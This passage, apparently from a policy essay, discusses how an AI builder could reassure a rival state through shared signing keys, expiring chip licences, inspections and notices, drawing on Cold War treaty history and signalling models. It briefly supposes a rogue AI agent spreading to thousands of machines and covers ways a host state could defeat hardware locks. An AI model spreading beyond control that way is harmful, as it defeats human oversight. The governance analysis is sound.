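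The balanced membership gives the rival much more protection but makes the neutral state a target for bribes and threats. The rival, its ally and the neutral state could also use the system against the builder. Requiring the target's own signature protects both sides from such use, whoever holds the other fragments. However, a rogue agent could then find refuge in any member state that refused to sign.

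**Deadlock is a serious danger in an emergency.** Suppose a rogue agent is spreading through a country outside the group, and each key holder has a 90% chance of answering within an hour. If all five are willing to approve, the chance of getting the three required signatures in time is 99%. If the rival and its ally refuse because of an unrelated quarrel, the other three must all answer, and the chance falls to 73%. An agent that started on 1,000 machines and doubled every four hours would be on 64,000 a day later.

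Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body's director could tighten or otherwise change some limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A stabilization system could use a similar rule, but would need a much shorter period. Any one state might be able to order the system to isolate infected machines for 24 hours, on networks whose owners had agreed in advance. Anything longer, or any intrusion into other machines, would need three signatures. The state could not renew its own order, because it could then keep extending the isolation by declaring new emergencies.

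Stopping the system should require agreement from fewer states than using it, but probably from more than one. If one state could stop it alone, an aggressor could switch off everybody's defences just before attacking. Requiring two would make this harder, though an aggressor and its ally could still do it together.

The state that hosts the machines might try to avoid the vote. Its soldiers could occupy the data centre, and its engineers could try to remove the processor that checks signatures. A remote kill switch would not help if the host had already cut the cables. Licences that expire would be safer, because the machines would stop working unless the other states kept renewing the licences.

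The length of the licence then determines how much harm the host could do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a device with a three-month licence could ignore new rules for that long. At the earlier rate of about 15,600 intrusions a day, 10,000 seized copies could attempt 1.4 million in 90 days. A one-day licence would limit them to about 15,600 attempts, but a two-day cable fault would then prevent an honest builder from renewing its licence and disable its defence.

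Expiring licences also depend on locks that the host's engineers cannot break, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such measures to provide perfect security. A model's weights must be readable inside the machine while the model runs. If the host extracted them, it could run the model on ordinary chips without the other states' signatures.

Spreading AI computers among many countries, as Oppenheimer's group wanted to do with atomic plants, helps less than spreading the plants would have. A country that seized a fifth of the atomic plants would get roughly a fifth of their output, but a country that seized one data centre might get the entire model. Engineers could put different layers of the model in different countries, but data would then have to cross borders for every word the model produced, which might make the model too slow to stop a fast attack.

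### Objections and replies

Governments may take too long to create a joint body. The Coal and Steel Community began work about two years after Schuman proposed it, and Intelsat reached global coverage five years after its founding. Frontier AI could change a great deal in that time. Intelsat's founders saved time by signing an interim agreement among a small group and negotiating a permanent one later. An AI builder could do the same, but if it began with its allies, the rival would be outside during the most worrying period. Starting with a narrower agreement between the two states, on licences or emergency orders, might reassure the rival sooner.

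A joint body also gives spies more opportunities to steal secrets. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took centrifuge designs home for Pakistan's bomb programme. Fear of leaks can also do damage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how reports in February 1946 of Soviet spies reduced American support for international control, even among scientists. In a September 1945 survey, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% doubted that the United States could keep it for long.

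The danger is smaller if members share control without sharing the technology. A state can hold part of a signing key without seeing the model's weights, much as the French plant's operators can run Urenco's centrifuges without learning how they work. But the state would need enough information to judge each order, and a detailed description of a target could reveal what the system can detect. It would also want inspectors to confirm that the machines accept only orders signed with the key.

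The greatest risk of a successful joint project is that it might become too powerful. Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, and an AI body with a similar lead could dominate its own members or help a few of them dominate everyone else. Forethought replies that democratic countries would demand checks on the project because each would fear losing power to the others. That is a fair argument for partners, but it would do little to reassure a government outside the group. Aarne and Petrie warn that even within the group, a large majority could write rules that slowed down the chips or models one state relied on, so major states would probably insist on a veto.

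The founders could reduce this danger by giving the joint body only the stabilization system and leaving other AI development to national projects under agreed limits. The body would then have less power to abuse, but a national project might overtake it, and the defence would fail against the kind of system that rivals fear most.

Finally, a member might leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would break an AI agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe that harms everyone, at 0. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting pays when

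*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should defect only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. A host that could seize most of the shared machines might well expect better odds than that, so the machines' location affects both whether the agreement survives and what happens if it fails.

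Chip locks could make the problem worse. Under an agreement that relied only on inspection, the other states could start racing as soon as they detected a violation. If locks enforced the rules, a state that secretly learned to break its own locks could pull ahead while the other states were still restricted by theirs. The designers could let the remaining members unlock their chips by majority vote once they had proof that a member had defected. This would reduce the defector's lead but also free every other state to race.

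## Combining the measures and checking whether rivals believe them

Joint control could protect a rival better than most other measures, but few governments would accept it at first, so a builder will probably have to combine several weaker measures. Whether the combination works depends on officials in the rival's capital, who may not notice what the builder wants them to notice.

### How governments read intentions

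In signalling models, a rival that sees a costly action revises its beliefs to match. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo checked this assumption against archival records in an article, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), and a book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

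She found that leaders gave great weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they met, while intelligence services mostly inferred intentions from military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Costly actions also mattered, but officials seldom agreed on which ones were good evidence of intentions.

Reagan began to change his mind in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted American terms for the INF Treaty. In 1988, Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and independent courts, which persuaded Reagan and Shultz that Soviet aims had changed. But Reagan also kept citing the impressions he had formed at four summits. He was also impressed that the Soviet Union let some people leave after he privately gave Gorbachev their names, though this concession did nothing to weaken the Soviet military.

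Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same treaty and withdrawal but still believed in the Soviet Union's "long-term aggressive designs". American intelligence analysts described Gorbachev's policies as tactical throughout 1988 and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after the president did. Gorbachev announced troop cuts in December 1988, but American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the cuts had begun.

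Personal impressions can also be disastrously wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia six months later.

Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies judging dictatorships, so Chinese or Russian leaders may weigh evidence differently. Still, her findings suggest that a builder should send different signals to leaders and to analysts. A leader may respond to a visible act that grants a personal request. If Xi asked the builder to remove American monitoring software from a particular port's network, it could do so within a week while Chinese technicians watched. Analysts need things they can count every year, such as chips, sites and running copies, and they may not believe a promise until the builder carries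 it out. Officials like Weinberger may dismiss every signal, and only a limit on what the builder can do is likely to affect their advice.

### A package for a cyber-defence system

Suppose a builder plans to find and repair software flaws in its own networks and those of 30 consenting countries. It offers its rival three measures:

1. Unilateral steps: it publishes the flaws it finds within 90 days and passes a law requiring legislative approval before anyone uses the system against another state.
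2. Notification: it adopts the sample rule for training runs, deployments and incidents.
3. Inspection: it registers its chips and sites, and neutral technicians examine whichever ones the rival selects.

The rival starts with even odds that the builder is restrained. As before, for each measure it multiplies the odds by the restrained type's acceptance rate divided by the other type's. The ratios below are invented.

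| Measure | Ratio | Combined ratio | Belief in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 50% |
| Unilateral steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Notification | 1.1 | 1.65 | 62% |
| Inspection | 2.5 | 4.125 | 80% |

The rival's suspicion ends at 19.5%, just below the 20% threshold for attacking in the earlier example. Without inspection, it stays at about 38%, and the rival attacks unless something, such as a hard limit, has reduced the loss it fears from 100 units to 53 or less.

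Weak signals can therefore prevent an attack when an imperfect limit alone would not. In the earlier example, a limit cut the loss to 30 but left a 25% chance of breakout, and a rival with a 50% suspicion attacked. If signals lowered its suspicion to 38%, the rival would hold back, even if the chance of breakout were almost one in three. But if the package has no inspectors, the rival needs another way to check the limit. It could count chips that the builder had placed in a third country, but not the copies running in the builder's own data centres.

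Leaving out notification could be a serious mistake, even though it raises belief by only two percentage points in the table. The ratio of 1.1 could mean that 99% of restrained builders would give notice and 90% of aggressive ones would. An aggressive builder would then be ten times as likely to refuse, and a refusal alone would raise the rival's suspicion from 50% to 91%.

The builder also has to avoid measures that undermine each other. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, discusses this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Protecting an AI industry can deter attacks on it, while leaving it exposed can reassure a rival, so a state cannot maximise both deterrence and reassurance. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and in better methods of tracing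 attackers, since neither gives the builder much offensive power.

He also advises the leading state not to oversell what advanced AI could do for its military. This would be one of the least demanding measures in any package, but the American government has little influence on how AI is discussed compared with companies that want to attract investors.

### Why the real total is lower

Multiplying the ratios treats each measure as separate evidence, but governments usually decide on the measures as a package. Suppose every builder that accepted inspection, whether restrained or aggressive, would also take the other two steps. The rival would then learn no more from all three than from inspection alone. Its belief that the builder is restrained would reach only 71%, and it would attack. Even if only notification added nothing, that belief would reach only 79%, one percentage point too low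 to prevent an attack.

An aggressive builder that expects the rival to reason this way will first imitate the measures that hardly hinder it, supplying plenty of notices and published flaws. It will also reconsider inspection. A ratio of 2.5 could mean that 90% of restrained builders and 36% of aggressive ones would accept inspectors. If accepting inspectors makes the package just convincing enough to prevent an attack, some aggressive builders that would have refused now have a strong reason to agree. Once 45% of them accept, the ratio falls to 2, belief in restraint drops to 77% and the package fails.

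The builder should aim well past the threshold and choose measures, such as publishing flaws and allowing inspection, that protect the rival even when an aggressor adopts them. Evidence is also more independent when its sources don't all answer to the same office. If an opposition party votes for the oversight law and an allied government holds one of the keys, the rival has reason to count these as separate signals. If one leader controls the legislature, the companies and the courts, the rival should probably treat signals from all three as a single signal.

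### Which steps come first

Inspection and hard limits have to be in place before the builder deploys the system. Inspectors who arrive afterwards cannot tell how many copies of the model the builder has already hidden, and a builder that has grown much stronger has less reason to accept limits. Starting early also gives a rival's analysts time to believe what they see. If they need a year, as American analysts did, measures that begin at deployment will come too late to influence them.

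| Measure | When to start | Does it need reciprocity? | If the rival gives nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws, oversight laws | At once | No | Continue |
| Incident notices | Before the first foreign deployment | No, though the rival's own notices would help | Continue, because silence endangers both sides |
| Chip register and inspections | At least a year before deployment | Eventually | Keep to the agreed visits, but open no new sites |
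| Hard limits and shared keys | Before deployment | Yes, if the rival is building a similar system | Let the limit lapse on a date set in advance |
| Shared technology | After inspections have worked for some time | Yes | Withhold it |

Rivals can reciprocate without making equal cuts. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept nuclear limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that the two larger powers had to make cuts first. A rival that is behind in AI would object in the same way to equal caps on computing power, which would lock in its disadvantage. The builder could instead ask it, for example,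 to answer the incident line or end attacks on data centres.

Other countries will also watch what the builder and its rival do. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, warned that China would probably speed up its own buildup if the United States and Russia deployed more nuclear weapons (The Moscow Times, 2026). Similarly, if the builder and its main rival agreed on a high cap for their defensive systems, a third country might treat the cap as a target.

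Sometimes a rival will accept a concession and offer nothing in return. The builder should not assume too quickly that this has happened, since the rival's agencies may still be arguing over what the concession means. If a year passes without any response, it still makes sense to follow Osgood's advice and keep up the small steps without taking larger risks.

A builder can more easily stop a concession without a quarrel if it stated the conditions at the start. For example, Liang reports that when New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the treaty's limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Mueller likewise thinks that rewards work best when the benefits continue but depend on good behaviour. Incident notices should be an exception, because a builder that stopped sending them as a punishment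 would raise the risk of an accidental war.

### Drexler's case for pressure

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler proposes that a builder press its rival to accept an arrangement that would make both sides safer, rather than wait until the rival is persuaded. In his illustrative payoffs, each state gains 95 if both choose defence. If only one seeks dominance, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, either could gain 100 or lose 100. With these numbers, a state would need more than a 97.5% chance of winning the race to prefer it to mutual defence.

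Drexler thinks states race anyway because they assume stable defence is technically impossible, because their armed forces exist to win, and because they fear the other side will exploit any cooperation. The dangers of the race itself, and to a lesser extent ordinary diplomatic leverage, could push states to overcome these obstacles.

Drexler relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threatening a punishment that a state may not want to carry out and warning of something it would have reason to do anyway. A builder could warn its rival that without an agreement both will go on building weapons whose effects neither can predict. Drexler expects such a warning to be more believable and less provocative than a threat, and he expects some of the rival's own officials to support it. If the rival understands that mutual defence is feasible and still refuses, Drexler treats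 the refusal as a possible sign of hostility, which gives the builder a reason to arm faster.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) partly supports this argument. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They tend to accelerate when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. When they think the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Convincing both governments of the danger is therefore useful, but it does not replace an agreement.

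The main objection is that pressure undoes reassurance. When a state that is arming quickly issues a warning, a suspicious official is likely to hear it as a threat. If the rival refuses and the builder arms faster, the rival sees the behaviour it feared. The rival may also refuse for reasons unrelated to aggression, as Iraq did when it blocked inspectors because it feared a coup. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in coercion. A target will give in only if it believes that the punishment will then stop, but the steps that make a threat believable can make a promise to stop harder to believe. Drexler himself acknowledges that threats have "potentially toxic side-effects".

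Under his payoffs, a state also has some temptation to cheat, since it gains 100 by secretly seeking dominance while the other cooperates, but 95 if it cooperates too. Inspection could remove this temptation fairly easily. If discovery restarted an even race, worth zero on average, a 5% chance of discovery would cancel the gain from cheating. But deterring a leader who valued dominance at 200 would require a chance of more than 50%.

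Pressure and reassurance are easiest to combine when the rival knows what would end the pressure. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, for example, Moscow knew that dismantling the radar would satisfy Washington. By contrast, Washington has not tied its chip controls to any particular step by Beijing. A builder should also prefer pressure that does not increase its own ability to attack. Delaying a trade deal would damage a reassurance package less than doubling the number of offensive cyber units would.

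### How three treaties ended

A rival has to consider both whether the builder is sincere about the measures and how long they will last. Three of the agreements that came out of the end of the Cold War have recently lapsed, and the United States had already shown that a state could lawfully leave such an agreement when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

| Treaty | How it ended | Main reasons given | Notice |
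|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1987 | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile, and China was not bound | Six months |
| Open Skies, 1992 | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Washington objected to Russian limits on flights. Moscow said that America's allies would not promise to keep their images from Washington | Six months each time |
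| New START, 2010 | It expired in February 2026 | The United States wanted a different treaty | None, since the treaty set its own end date |

The dispute over the INF Treaty lasted for years because inspections had ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, which Russia denied. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the disputed missile's launch canister, but the United States dismissed this as insufficient. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. If a builder accepts a limit with no end date, inspections should continue for as long as the limit does.

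The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. Congress had passed a law requiring the government to warn it 120 days before giving notice of leaving. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers later concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. A domestic law may therefore be weak evidence to a rival that a builder will restrain itself. One departure can also cause another. Russia left after the United States did because it feared that American allies would keep flying over its territory while it lost its own flights over the United States.

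New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed a single five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021 (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to DW (2026), Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated". Liang reports that Washington never formally answered Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year. Even so, shortly before the treaty expired, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) judged that the expectation of compliance still influenced both sides' behavior.

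That expectation may not last. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could move ahead quickly if both countries began loading stored warheads onto their missiles. An AI builder could exceed its limits even faster, so six months' notice would give rivals little protection unless the limits stayed physically in force. Inspectors should remain, and the other states should keep their keys, until the notice period ends. An agreement that renews automatically unless a party objects would also be safer than one that needs a president's reply to continue.

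### Signs of success and failure

The builder can look for signs that the rival is reassured, namely changes in the rival's behaviour that would be hard to explain if the reassurance had failed. It needs records from before the package of measures began, so that it can identify these changes, and it should look at several signs together, because each could have a cause other than reassurance.

| What to watch | Suggests that the rival is reassured | Suggests that it is not | How it could mislead |
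|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money moves towards repairing the rival's own networks | Offensive cyber units and hidden data centres grow suddenly | A weak economy can also cut budgets |
| Sabotage | Attempts to damage power and cooling systems become rarer | Intruders plant code in those systems or threaten staff | Attackers may only have become harder to detect |
| Alert levels | Forces stay at normal readiness during announced exercises | Forces go on alert despite the notice | The alert may concern another country |
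| Inspection requests | The rival asks regularly and follows up on what it finds | It stops asking, or asks mainly about weak points in the buildings | A trusting rival may also ask less often |
| Internal debate | Officials and journals disagree about what the builder wants | Everyone repeats that it wants to dominate, and doubters lose their posts | A government can stage a debate for foreign readers |

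A fall in sabotage is particularly easy to misread. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might never want to attack American AI projects. They might expect to copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case they would spy on the projects and leave them running. They may also doubt that Washington could control a powerful system that a private laboratory had built. The absence of attacks would then be weak evidence that they trusted American intentions.

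Disagreement within a rival's government may be an early sign of progress. Yarhi-Milo describes repeated clashes in the late 1980s between Shultz and Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, over whether Soviet aims had changed. A Soviet observer who read only the intelligence estimates would have concluded that Gorbachev's reassurances had failed, but listening only to Reagan would have suggested that they had succeeded. The builder needs to know which of the rival's officials have changed their minds and whether those officials control the decisions that worry the builder.

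The builder's own officials will be just as selective in what they notice. Those who designed the package will want to see success, while its opponents will explain success away. The builder can guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as failure. For instance, it might decide to halt new concessions if there are two confirmed attempts within six months to damage its power supply. A team that had no part in the design could then judge whether that condition had been met.

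### What Beijing seems to believe

There is little public evidence of what Chinese leaders think about American aims in AI, and much of it comes from state media. Chinese suspicion of American policy predates the current AI race. Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article cited Chinese officials who saw that policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". In September 2026 a Chinese state magazine asked whether the leading powers could compete without letting their rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation" (Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026)). Officials who think the United States is trying to hold back China's growth can cite chip controls as concrete evidence.

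Some Chinese statements would help a builder explain a defence against rogue AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, which warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

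jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If officials agree with them, they probably put a low chance on American dominance and can tolerate a good deal of suspicion. They could lose that calm quickly if a stabilization system performed better than they expected.

Another easy check is to compare what the two governments publish. If only the builder's side has announced a promise, as happened with the AI guardrails Trump described after meeting Xi in November, the builder should not count it as a sign of trust. Analysts doubted that the leaders' talks would settle the dispute over AI (*Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, The Straits Times, 2026).

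American officials can also damage a reassurance by how they defend it at home. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing. She argued for AI talks because they would show Washington where China was succeeding and failing, and asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu no longer speaks for the government, but Mueller warns that foreign audiences will nearly always find words that fit their existing suspicions. To reassure China with inspectors and incident lines, Washington would have to stop promoting them as sources of intelligence, even though the intelligence argument may be the one most likely to persuade sceptics in Congress.
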